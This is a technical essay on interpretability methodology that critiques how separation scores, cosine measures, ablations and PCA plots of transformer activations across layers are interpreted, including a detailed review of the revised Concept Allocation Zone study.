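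Their favoured explanation is that each attention or feed-forward block normalises the stream to a standard size before reading it, so the block has no direct measure of the stream's size. That makes it hard to erase old information by subtracting exactly the right amount. It is easier to write new information at a larger scale and let the old information shrink in comparison.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers a simpler argument. If $L$ layers each add an independent vector of length 1, their sum typically has length $\sqrt L$. The next layer must write a vector of about that length to have a comparable effect, so the updates grow too.

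How much the norm grows depends on the model. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that it grows by a factor of 4.4 over the layers analysed in Qwen3-8B-Base but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Heimersheim and Turner found some EleutherAI models in which the norm falls over part of the depth. One standard correction therefore won't work for every distance curve. CLUE's subtraction doesn't remove the effect of norm growth, because both activations come from the same layer and any scale factor they share remains in the difference.

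A rising distance between the class means shows that the later updates differ on average between the classes, because layers only add to the stream. But if the spread grows just as fast, the classes become no easier to tell apart.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) plotted both probe accuracy and the distance between class means across layers. They sorted 1,128 exam-style questions by Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale from recalling facts to creating something new. In four models with 32 to 36 layers, cross-validated probes reached 90 per cent accuracy at layers 2, 4, 4 and 11. Accuracy then stayed stable, while the distance between the means of neighbouring levels kept growing with depth.

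Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude from the distances that deeper layers actively amplify the distinctions between levels. But the probes gained almost nothing from those layers, so growth in overall scale is a simpler explanation. They don't report the within-class spread, which is needed to rule that out. Henry divides by this spread to correct for changes in scale.

### Harmful prompts in Phi-3

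Cosine scores ignore overall scale but have a related weakness. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David Cappelli measured how far harmful and benign prompts separate inside Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, using one minus the cosine between the class means. At layer 16, this score was 0.0632 in the residual stream and 0.3924 in the output of the MLP (the feed-forward block). Cappelli calls the residual stream a "noisy highway" and advises researchers to stop training probes on it.

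He also measured the score at several points in the layer. It was 0.1793 at the input, 0.2931 after attention and 0.3924 at the MLP output, then fell to 0.0632 after the layer added its output to the stream. In the five other models he lists, the best position inside a layer scored 2.0 to 3.9 times as high as the stream.

The post gives no classification results. By default, its code compares eight harmful questions, such as how to make a bomb, with eight benign ones, such as how to bake a cake. The code reads only the residual stream, so it can't reproduce the MLP figures. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post for relying on AI-written text. Cappelli says that AI helped with the drafting but that the data and code are his own.

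### The same difference, a different offset

As noted earlier, the cosine score depends on where the classes sit relative to the origin. To see how strongly, write the two class means as $c+\delta/2$ and $c-\delta/2$. The vector $\delta$ is the difference between the classes, and $c$ is the offset they share. When the two are perpendicular,

$$1-\cos(\mu_A,\mu_B)=\frac{2\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{4\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

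The score is $2/401$, or about 0.005, when the class difference has length 1 and the offset has length 10. If the offset has length 1 instead, the score is $2/5$, or 0.4. The second score is about 80 times the first, but a linear classifier would do equally well in both cases because its intercept absorbs any shared offset.

Cappelli's code scales both class means to length 1, which makes $c$ and $\delta$ exactly perpendicular. His two figures therefore correspond to an offset that is 2.8 times as long as the class difference in the stream and about the same length as it in the MLP output. The sixfold gain reflects this change in relative length, which could occur even if the classes separate equally well in both places.

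The score can also fall when a layer adds useful information to the stream. Suppose the stream has an offset of 10 and the MLP output has an offset of 1, perpendicular to the stream's. Both have a class difference of 1, in the same direction. Their sum has a class difference of 2, double the stream's, but its score is only 0.02, compared with 0.4 for the MLP output alone. Someone who compared these two scores might wrongly conclude that the signal collapsed when the layer added it to the stream.

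In Phi-3 the stream also scored lower after layer 16 than before it. This could happen if the shared parts of the stream and the two updates point in similar directions while the class differences point in different directions or partly cancel. If they cancel, harmfulness might actually become harder to read. Testing a classifier before and after the layer would show whether this happens, which can't be determined from the cosines.

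The offset affects the noise floor as well. Suppose two prompts have an average cosine of $r$, whatever their class. With $n$ prompts per class, each scaled to length 1, random labels give a score of about

$$\frac{1-r}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With eight prompts per class, the floor is 0.06 when $r$ is 0.65 and 0.40 when $r$ is 0.16. Random labels would therefore give almost exactly Cappelli's two scores if the similarity $r$ between prompts were 0.65 in the stream and 0.16 in the MLP output. The model surely represents questions about bombs and cakes differently, so his scores are probably not all noise. But he reports no scores for shuffled labels, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two scores comes from the floor.

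Shared offsets are common. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160m into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine between two centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after they subtracted the overall mean from the activations. They compare the effect to a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth even if they are far from each other.

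Subtracting the mean works for comparing many vectors, but it can't fix a score based on two class means. If the classes are the same size, the subtraction leaves $\delta/2$ and $-\delta/2$. These point in opposite directions, so the score is 2 at every layer for any labels.

### Is the MLP output a better place to probe?

Cappelli's advice may still have some merit. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for harmful intent on chemistry-related prompts in three models. Probes on MLP and attention activations outperformed probes on the residual stream by 7 to 12 per cent on a logarithmic version of AUROC. The advantage was smaller in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), which used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes on attention outputs had an average test accuracy of 0.90, against 0.89 for the residual stream,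 and 0.65 against 0.60 on data from a different distribution. These gains support trying other positions within a layer, but they are far smaller than a factor of six.

A better probe on the MLP output also wouldn't show that the concept forms there. The MLP computes its output from the stream at the same token, so any information in the output was already in the stream, though perhaps in a form a linear probe can't read. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) therefore separately measures what a probe can read from a block's update and how the update changes what is readable in the stream.

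### A few very large dimensions

Much of the offset can come from a few dimensions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four older models with 768 dimensions each. In the last layer of one of them, XLNet, a single dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. One layer earlier, one dimension accounted for more than 99 per cent of the average cosine similarity between random tokens.

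Such dimensions often also vary greatly, which distorts raw distances. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 20 and the same mean in both classes, while a real class difference of length 2 lies in the other dimensions. With 50 examples per class, the sample means in the first dimension will typically differ by chance by about $20\sqrt{2/50}=4$. The measured distance is then about $\sqrt{4^2+2^2}\approx4.5$, and four-fifths of its square is noise from that one dimension.

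Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine were not the ones that mattered most to the predictions. To correct for this, they standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Brzozowski and Chung object to the division because it depends on the coordinates in which the model happens to store its activations, and they consider subtracting the mean sufficient. Subtracting the mean removes an offset, but a dimension with very high variance would still dominate the distances.

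Large values of this kind also occur in newer models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as pervasive and traces their appearance to a single input channel of one feed-forward block. They can also depend on the token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds them in only two dimensions of LLaMA2-7B. When the text contains a full stop or line break, there are four very large values, two at the first token and two at the first full stop or line break. A researcher who reads activations at the final full stop may therefore find a huge value in a text with one sentence and an ordinary value in a text with several. If one class has more single-sentence texts, the distance between the classes will partly measure punctuation.

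### When the average hides a clear signal

Average scores can also miss a concept that is easy to detect. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every text token or image patch by its dot product with a concept direction. They then compared tokens labelled as belonging to the concept with tokens from samples without the concept.

On OpenSurfaces, a set of images labelled by material and surface, the scores of the concept's tokens and the other tokens overlapped heavily in early layers. Goldberg and colleagues measured the share of the concept's tokens that scored above the 98th percentile of the other tokens. This share rose with depth and levelled off in the middle layers at an average of about 0.4, so even at the best layer most of the concept's tokens scored much like the rest.

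A small group of tokens still scored extremely high, and these identified the concept well. Goldberg and colleagues built a detector that uses only the highest-scoring token in each sample. They tuned its threshold on validation data, then used test data to compare the detector with others that use the average token or the last one. The table gives F1 scores for linear concept directions in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct.

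| Dataset | Highest token | Average token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold detected more of those tokens but produced too many false alarms. The 98th percentile would be too low for many samples, since 2 per cent of unrelated tokens exceed it by definition.

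An average can greatly understate such a signal, as an invented example shows. Suppose unrelated tokens have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each text that contains the concept, 5 of 100 tokens have scores centred on 6, and the other 95 score like unrelated tokens. Comparing all the tokens from the two groups of texts gives an AUROC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing. Yet a threshold of about 4 on the highest token score in each text would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

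## The Concept Allocation Zone study and its revision

The score $S$ does not change with the scale of the activations, as raw distances do, or with their offset, as cosines do. Henry used it in a study of where concepts form, which he published in May 2026 and revised in August. He computed $S$ at every layer of 35 models for seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. The models come from eight families and have 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, Henry used 250 pairs of texts, in which one text expresses the concept and the other does not, and read the activation at the last token.

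Henry is the sole author, and nobody else has replicated the work. He says Anthropic's Claude contributed substantially, including to the validation design, the drafting and the code review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote all the texts for the seven concepts, so the study measures each concept as it appears in that model's writing. Henry calls this the most significant limitation.

### From a curve to zones

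Many of the curves have several peaks, so Henry divides the layers into zones instead of picking a single best layer. His software marks every local peak that stands out from its surroundings by at least 0.5 per cent of the curve's maximum. It cuts the curve at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks, then merges neighbouring stretches if the dip between their peaks is shallower than 3 per cent of the maximum. Each remaining stretch of layers is a Concept Allocation Zone. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the curve for temporal order has two zones, with peaks at layers 4 and 12. The average is 2.20 zones per concept in each model.

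The first zone starts at the first layer and the last one ends at the final layer, so every layer belongs to a zone and every curve has at least one. For causation in GPT-2-XL, a single zone covers all 48 layers. The existence of a zone is therefore no evidence that a concept forms there. Random labels would also produce zones, probably several, because their $S$ averages only about 0.09 with 250 examples per class. At that average, a 3 per cent dip is less than 0.003 deep, and chance differences between layers could easily exceed that. Henry compared the weakest zones with a permutation baseline in only five of 28 base models.

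To grade the zones, he gives each one a score:

$$\text{zone score}=\frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar S}\times\left(1+\frac{C}{\bar C}\right)\times\sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{N}}$$

Prominence is the height of the peak above the higher of the two low points beside it, and $\bar S$ is the average of $S$ over all layers. $C$, which Henry calls coherence, is the share of the total variance along the first principal component at the peak, and $\bar C$ is its average over all layers. The width is the number of layers in the zone, and $N$ is the number in the model. Henry calls a zone "major" if it scores above 0.5 and "gentle" if it scores below 0.05. He stresses that the score measures how prominent a zone is, not how much it matters to the model.

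### What changed between May and August

The August version corrects many of the figures in the first one.

| Quantity | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak for credibility in GPT-2-XL | Layer 29 (60% of depth) | Layer 45 (94% of depth) |
| $S$ at that peak | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| Zones per concept in each model | 3.4 | 2.20 |
| Median agreement on concept order (τ) | 0.473 | 0.05 |
| Predictions supported | One, and another in part | None |

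The credibility peak moved 16 layers between the May and August versions, from a little past the middle of the network to almost the end. The model was the same, but Henry had rebuilt the data with a full 250 pairs per concept, up from what seems to have been about 200. He describes the curve as having an early and a late mode, with the late one now dominant. The negation peak in GPT-2-XL could shift in a similar way, because its two zones peak at layers 13 and 19 with almost equal scores, 0.44 and 0.41.

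The measured peak also depends on the choice of texts. Henry repeated the peak analysis on four models with a second dataset, written by 14 language models. Broad categories of concept kept their order, but the median shift in a concept's peak was 9.4 per cent of the model's depth, or between four and five layers in a 48-layer model.

The figure for concept order measures whether concepts peak in the same sequence in different models. Henry ranked the concepts by depth in each model and compared that ranking with the average over models, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of concept pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 0.473 means that the rankings agree on about 74 per cent of pairs, and a τ of 0.05 means about 53 per cent, which is hardly better than chance.

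Much of the difference comes from how Henry chooses which zone represents a concept when it has several in a model. For the August figure of 0.05, he uses the zone with the highest zone score. If he uses the zone with the tallest peak in $S$ instead, the median τ on the same data is 0.43. He treats 0.05 as the main result because the zone score is now his standard, but he reports both. His later study of 17 concepts in 28 base models uses the tallest peak to order the concepts and finds a median τ of 0.404.

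Henry can no longer reconstruct exactly how he calculated the May figure, including whether each model's own ranking counted towards the average. If it did, 26 models with completely unrelated rankings would typically give a τ of about 0.13 rather than zero, because each ranking would partly be compared with itself. That is too small to explain 0.473, but a slightly positive τ could be meaningless.

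Henry had published seven predictions on his website on 5 April 2026, before running the full analysis. In August he rated three of them as not supported. One was the shared concept order. Another was that deleting a concept would work best in the middle of its zone, but in several model families it worked best after the zone. The third was that early peaks reflect individual words and late peaks reflect their combination. The directions at both peaks were almost perpendicular to the vectors of related words, with cosines of about 0.02 and no reliable difference between the peaks.

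The other four predictions remain open, for reasons such as too few concepts or a premise that didn't hold. One of them is that representations in different models match best at similar depths. In May, Henry counted this prediction as supported because it held in all 563 comparisons. He later withdrew the verdict because a proper test needs null controls that he hadn't run.

### What a given score guarantees

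Chance doesn't explain the credibility peak of 1.17. The peak is 13 times the noise floor of 0.09, and the floor for Henry's data is probably even lower because the two texts in each pair share a topic.

$S$ also sets a lower limit on how well a classifier could separate the classes. To see why, write $\delta=\mu_A-\mu_B$ for the true difference between the class means and $\Sigma_W$ for the average within-class covariance. Along the difference-of-means direction, the standardised gap is

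$$g(\delta)=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma_W\,\delta}}$$

The variance along any single direction can't exceed the total variance in all directions, so $\delta^\top\Sigma_W\,\delta\le\lVert\delta\rVert^2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W$. Putting this into the denominator gives

$$g(\delta)\ge\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W}}=S$$

The best direction separates the classes at least as well as $\delta$ does, so its gap $g$ is also at least $S$. The gap equals $S$ only if all the variance lies along $\delta$. For normally distributed classes with equal spread, the ideal accuracy is $\Phi(g/2)$, so if the true $S$ is 1.17, the ideal accuracy is at least 72 per cent.

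But $S$ sets no upper limit, and the true value can be far above the guaranteed minimum. The table compares two invented layers with 1,000 dimensions and the same $S$.

| | Equal dimensions | One dominant dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class variance | 1 in every dimension | 900 in one, 100 shared by the rest |
| Distance between class means | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| $S$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| SD along the class difference | 1 | 30 |
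| Standardised gap | 6.3 | 0.21 |
| Ideal accuracy | 99.9% | 54% |

In the right-hand column, the class difference lies along the dominant dimension. If it lay along one of the weak dimensions instead, $S$ would still be 0.2, but the gap would be about 20 and a classifier could separate the classes perfectly. $S$ could therefore stay flat while a concept went from barely to perfectly readable.

The zone score makes this worse. Coherence is about 1 per cent in the left-hand layer, where accuracy is 99.9 per cent, and 90 per cent in the right-hand layer, where accuracy is 54 per cent. In a model where coherence averages 45 per cent, the coherence factors for these layers would be 1.02 and 3. For a given $S$, a class difference is hardest to detect when it lies along the dominant direction, yet Henry treats high coherence together with high $S$ as the sign of a well-formed concept.

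### Deleting the direction behind the score

Henry also tested the zones by ablation, which here means deleting a concept's direction from the activations at a layer. If $u$ is the difference-of-means direction scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

$$x'=x-(x\cdot u)\,u$$

Since $\delta$ points along $u$, this removes the entire distance between the class means, so $S$ drops to zero at the altered layer no matter how the examples are labeled. Henry acknowledges that this is circular and says that only the effect at the final layer is informative.

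Measuring $S$ at the final layer does test whether later layers rebuilt the difference that the deletion removed. If $S$ is still low there, they did not. But the result also depends on the depth of the deletion, because a deletion near the end leaves few layers to rebuild the difference, and a deletion at the final layer reduces $S$ by 100 per cent by construction.

Another problem with Henry's comparison of layers is that he chose the gentle zones because $S$ peaks there and the other layers because it doesn't, so he expects some gap from the selection alone. In his study of 28 base models, 98 per cent of deletions in gentle zones reduced separation by at least 20 percentage points, compared with 28 per cent at layers far from any peak. The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. Deletions in gentle zones meet a 5-point threshold about 1.7 times as often as deletions at the other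 layers, and a 50-point threshold about 20 times as often.

A small behavioural pilot avoided the circularity by measuring the models' next-token predictions instead of $S$. In 27 of 28 models, deleting the concept's direction affected the predictions in a way that was specific to that direction, so the models do seem to use what lies along it. But deleting it at a peak did not have a significantly larger effect than deleting it at a matched control layer. The pilot only tested deletions at single layers, and a larger study might find a difference. So far, there is no behavioural evidence that the peaks of $S$ mark the layers that matter most.

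### Gemma-2 and the problem of estimating a direction

The Gemma-2 models show how ablation can miss a concept that a model uses. They have zones with high scores, but deleting the concept's direction had an unusually weak effect. Activation patching, which needs no estimated direction, recovered the concept almost completely.

Henry's companion paper *Geometric Evolution Maps* attributes the weak ablation result to an unstable estimate of the concept direction. For the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, probes trained on half the pairs had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999 on the other half, so the concepts were readable. But directions fitted separately to the two halves had an average cosine similarity of only 0.76, compared with 0.97 for seven other models. Deleting such a direction left the held-out AUROC unchanged at 0.95. In GPT-2, deleting the direction lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64.

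The size of this error follows from $S$. With $n$ examples per class in each half, the random error in each fitted direction has an average squared length of $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W/n$. The two errors are independent, so the expected cosine between the directions is about

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2+2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W/n}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{2}{nS^2}}$$

$S$ is a good guide to how many examples a difference-of-means direction needs, though it doesn't reliably show how readable a concept is. With 125 examples per class in each half, the expected cosine between the two halves' directions is 0.99 when $S$ is 1.17 and 0.71 when $S$ is 0.2.

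Henry fitted a curve of the same form, $1/(1+c/n)$, to measured cosines and found a median $c$ of about 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for GPT-2. If $c$ equals $2/S^2$, these medians correspond to $S$ values of about 0.2 and 0.8, or somewhat lower because the texts come in matched pairs. For a typical concept, reaching a cosine of 0.95 would take about 930 pairs in Gemma-2-2B but only about 63 in GPT-2. The Gemma figure extrapolates from the fitted curve, and a separate pilot suggested that even more pairs would be necessary. Henry used 250 pairs for every model. A zone score doesn't reveal the shortfall, because it is divided by the model's own average $S$ and can therefore be high even when $S$ is low throughout.

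The difference of means can also miss readable concepts in other models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* compares it with logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, for 17 concepts in six models. Both methods used the same layer and training texts, and Henry kept both texts of each pair on the same side of the train-test split. Average held-out AUROC was 0.965 for the difference of means and 0.998 for logistic regression. Most of that gap came from 22 of the 102 concept-model combinations, where the difference of means scored below 0.95 and logistic regression scored 0.119 higher on average. A curve built on class means would understate how readable those concepts are.

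### Pairs that measured something else

A stable direction with a high score can still represent the wrong concept. Henry asked 31 people to rate 180 pairs from the 17-concept dataset used in his companion papers, and 119 of the pairs were clean. None of the ten rated pairs for moral valence was clean. The texts that were supposed to lack moral content were morally bad instead of neutral, so the direction measured whether a text was morally good or bad, not whether it made a moral judgement.

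No separation score can detect this mistake, because the two groups of texts do differ and a probe can tell them apart perfectly. More pairs of the same kind would only make the estimate of the polarity direction more precise. The raters found the pairs reasonably good for 14 of the 17 concepts. The pairs for causation and deception had the same fault as those for moral valence, but less severely.

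Another error in the dataset was that about 72 per cent of the pairs for exfiltration (moving data out without permission) had their labels reversed. If the reversed pairs were otherwise typical, the measured difference of means would have had 44 per cent of its true length ($0.72-0.28$) and pointed in the opposite direction. Because $S$ depends only on the length, a curve would show a weaker concept but not the reversal. Henry has since corrected the labels and rerun the analysis.

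### Does the direction settle?

*Geometric Evolution Maps* also examines which layer a researcher should read a concept from. It tracks the difference-of-means direction through each zone, for 17 concepts in 29 base models. The direction turns substantially, with an average cosine of 0.285 between a zone's first and last layers. Some of this could be estimation error, which is larger where $S$ is low. But even with an $S$ of 0.1 at the first layer, the error from 250 pairs would lower the cosine of an unchanging direction only to about 0.75, so most of the turning is probably real. The average also depends on where the software draws the zone boundaries, because the direction has more room to turn in a wide zone.

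Henry originally concluded that a concept's direction settles once its zone ends, and that researchers should take it from the next layer, which he calls the handoff layer. To test this, he deleted the direction either at the peak of every zone or at every handoff layer, and measured the remaining separation at the final layer. In the August version, deleting it at the handoff layers removed more separation in 341 of 493 model-concept pairs (69 per cent).

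The May result was similar, at 68.5 per cent. In *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, a newsletter post about the first versions, Henry attributed this to the model having committed to a direction by then. The post also reported a much stronger effect in models with standard multi-head attention (78.3 per cent) than in models with grouped-query attention (47.1 per cent), a variant in which attention heads share some of their computation. That contrast has since disappeared with more models and new measurements. The later deletion worked better for most concepts in 13 of 17 multi-head models and 6 of 9 grouped-query models.

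A simpler explanation for the advantage of later deletion is that the model has fewer layers left to rebuild the difference. Henry had tried to rule this out in May with a control at a similar depth, and reported an advantage of 32.5 percentage points for the handoff layers. But the comparison was unfair because it deleted at every handoff layer, 2.57 on average, but at only one control layer, which was also much shallower than most of the handoff layers. Rerunning that design on the current data gives a larger advantage of 41.9 points.

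For the August version, Henry matched each handoff layer with its own control layer at nearly the same depth. The handoff layers did better than their controls in 263 of 493 cases, or 53 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance. On average they did 5.7 points worse, but two GPT-2 models account for this, because deletion often increased the separation in those models. Without those two, the handoff layers did 1.9 points better. Henry withdrew the claim that settling explains the result.

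The new control uses the nearest available layer, which is normally right beside the handoff layer, so the directions at the two layers are likely to be similar. A near-tie therefore shows that the exact boundary doesn't matter, but it is weak evidence about whether a direction needs to stop turning before it becomes useful.

Another of the original arguments for settling was partly true by construction. In May, the average cosine between the direction at the end of a zone and the direction at the handoff layer was 0.942. But the last zone in every model ends at the final layer and has no next layer, so the calculation compares the final layer with itself. This gives a cosine of exactly 1 for 493 of the 1,091 zones in the August data. The remaining zones average 0.828.

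The handoff layer is also hard to identify reliably. When Henry split the pairs in half and identified the layer separately in each half, the results matched in only 55 per cent of 134 cases. The layer's advantage over the peak hardly changed when he chose the layer on one half and measured the effect on the other, so the advantage doesn't depend on finding one particular layer.

Comparing held-out AUROC requires no deletion and covers a wider range of depth. For 17 concepts in six models, Henry fitted the difference of means at the peak of $S$ and at the handoff layer, then scored both directions on new pairs. The average AUROCs differed by 0.0055, and the confidence interval included zero. The direction fitted at the peak, where it was supposedly still turning, worked as well for reading the concept as the one fitted at the handoff layer, where it had supposedly settled.

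## Curves and clusters in PCA plots

Henry found that a concept's direction rotates across the layers. Many researchers look for changes like this by eye, in plots that reduce thousands of dimensions to two.

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which does not use the class labels. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two components gives the two-dimensional projection that keeps the most variance.

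### An arch with its peak near layer 11

In a forum post, one researcher compared concept vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and power-seeking in the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. The base model was trained only to predict text, while the chat model was trained further on human feedback. For each behaviour, the researcher ran multiple-choice questions through the model, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer. The vector at each layer was the difference between the two answers' average activations at the answer token.

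In a PCA plot of these vectors, those from before layer 8 are in about the same place, and the later ones form a rough inverted U that peaks around layer 11 or 12. The researcher took this as a sign that the representations diverge around layer 11, and suggested that they become more consistent once the model has extracted the high-level information it needs.

PCA produces a similar curve from a path with no structure, such as a random walk, in which each step is random and independent of the steps before it. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that PCA turns a long random walk in many dimensions into a set of cosine waves, with about 60 per cent of the variance in the first component.

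### Why random updates produce an arch

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a concept vector is a running total of the differences between the two classes' average updates. Suppose its 32 updates are independent random vectors of length 1 in thousands of dimensions. Such vectors are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance between the concept vectors at two layers $k$ updates apart is about $\sqrt k$.

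The first and last points are then $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$ apart, and the middle point is $\sqrt{16}=4$ from each of them. The three points form a right-angled triangle, with the middle point 2.8 from the line joining the ends. On a straight path, the middle point would be only 2.8 from each end.

PCA's first axis runs roughly from one end of the path to the other, because the path extends furthest that way. The largest remaining variation is the bulge in the middle, so the second axis puts both ends on one side and the middle on the other, which makes the path look like an arch when the two axes are plotted together.

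For a walk of $L$ equal steps, the position of layer $\ell$ on component $k$ is approximately proportional to

$$\frac1k\cos\left(\frac{\pi k\ell}{L}\right)$$

The first component is half a cosine wave and the second is a full one. Since $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The table shows the 32-step walk, scaled so that the first component runs from −1 to 1.

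| Layer | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | −1.00 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Second component | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

The sign of each component is arbitrary, so the same walk can appear as a U or an inverted U. The walk involves no process that develops steadily with depth and none that peaks halfway and fades, but readers can easily see both in the plot.

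Component $k$ accounts for about $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, or 61 per cent for the first and 15 per cent for the second. A high share is therefore not evidence that the curve is meaningful. In economics, *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) showed that a few components account for nearly all the variation in large sets of wandering time series, even if the series have no common factors. Researchers who apply the standard criteria for counting factors to such series will wrongly conclude that there are a few.

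The steps needn't be independent, either. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a result that Shinn published the same year under the title *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*: PCA produces wave-like components from data that merely change smoothly, or from signals that are shifted in time. The appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the reason for the shifts. Suppose many neurons follow one bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ runs early by a small time $\tau_i$. Its response is approximately

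$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

PCA then produces a second component shaped like the slope $z'$, although there is only one signal. The same would happen across layers instead of time if a concept's signal rose and fell once, but slightly earlier in some dimensions than in others.

### Why the peak need not be in the middle

In a PCA plot, a random walk with equal steps through 32 layers forms an arch that peaks at layer 16. A model's updates vary in size, which can move the peak. For example, if a vector doesn't change until layer 8, takes seven equal random steps by layer 15, and then stops changing, the arch peaks between layers 11 and 12. That peak might look like a real finding, even though every step is random.

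This invented case resembles the Llama 2 plot, where the vectors from before layer 8 also land close together. In such cases, the peak falls in the middle of the layers where the vector changes most. The lengths of the updates show where these layers are without PCA.

Updates tend to grow with depth, so using raw activations shifts the peak towards later layers. The researcher first published the Llama 2 plots from unnormalised data, then replaced them after a reader asked about normalisation. The broad pattern stayed the same, but the shape of the curve changed.

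### When a turning point is real

The reading of the Llama 2 plot may still be correct, because a process with real structure can look like a random walk under PCA. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein plotted the path of an image classifier's weights during training. The path looked almost identical to a random walk with a steady drift, even though the network had learned to classify 71 per cent of validation images correctly.

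Their analysis also covers paths that are partly pulled back towards the origin, as would happen if layers erased some of what earlier layers wrote. If each step removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the current vector, the path behaves like a plain random walk for roughly $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps. With 10 per cent erasure per layer, the path stops resembling a plain random walk after about five layers, but 1.5 per cent erasure per layer would be hard to see in a 32-layer model.

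Some researchers argue that PCA can reveal real stages of development. They conjecture that if a system develops in stages, the first component tends to track how far the system has developed, and the second tends to reverse direction at the midpoint of that development, even if this isn't halfway through in time. The conjecture has a partial proof and some supporting cases.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) plots a PCA path over training time instead of layers. The researchers trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. With an intermediate number of different training tasks, the models first approached a method that works for any task, then moved towards one that relies on memorising the training tasks. The PCA path also turns. The researchers warn against inferring turning points from PCA alone, but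 they trust this one because it is consistent with a separate measurement based on the loss.

Interventions can also distinguish a structured path from a random one. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment that moved the residual stream to a different point in PCA space at one layer and followed it through the rest of the model. In a random walk, the displacement would last, because later steps don't depend on the current position. After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream tended to return towards its usual path. Results were highly variable for displacements at layer 0 and even worse at layer 31, which is unsurprising with so little of the model left. The recovery is evidence that later layers respond to the stream's position, but it isn't evidence that any bend in the path marks a concept.

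For Llama 2, the better evidence is the cosine between the base model's vector and the chat model's vector, which the researcher computed at each layer without PCA. It started near 1 and fell, climbed back to about 0.9 around layer 11 for some behaviours, and then fell again. This supports a divergence after layer 11 for those behaviours, and the arch adds little further evidence. The random-walk result doesn't undermine the cosine measurement.

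### Testing a curve against random updates

A researcher can check whether the sizes of the updates are enough to explain a curve by replacing each update to the concept vector with a random vector of the same length. Adding these up gives a surrogate path. The researcher then applies any normalisation used on the real vectors and refits PCA to the surrogate. Repeating this a thousand times gives a distribution for the peak layer, or for any other feature the researcher chose beforehand. If the real updates vary much more in some directions than in others, the random ones should have the same covariance.

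This test checks whether updates at different layers are related, for example because later ones reverse earlier ones. In thousands of dimensions the surrogate curves can be almost identical to each other, so even a trivial relation between updates may be statistically significant. The size of the difference between the real curve and the surrogates is therefore more informative than the p-value. Even a large difference doesn't show that the model forms the concept at the bend. Showing that would require an intervention there.

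Shuffling each coordinate separately across layers, a common way to test PCA results, is the wrong comparison here because it destroys the continuity between layers. It leaves 33 unrelated points, whose principal components each hold about 3 per cent of the variance. Any random walk would easily pass this test, because its first principal component holds 61 per cent.

Shuffling the class labels of the texts is a simpler test, and it keeps the model's real updates. The researcher recomputes the concept vectors at every layer using the same shuffled labels, then plots them. If the shuffled labels produce the same arch with the same peak, the bend reflects how the model's activations change with depth and is not specific to sycophancy.

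### Clusters that hide or invent a difference

Other plots show individual texts as dots, coloured by class, with one panel for each layer. If the colours overlap at layer 5 and form two clusters at layer 20, the concept seems to have emerged between those layers.

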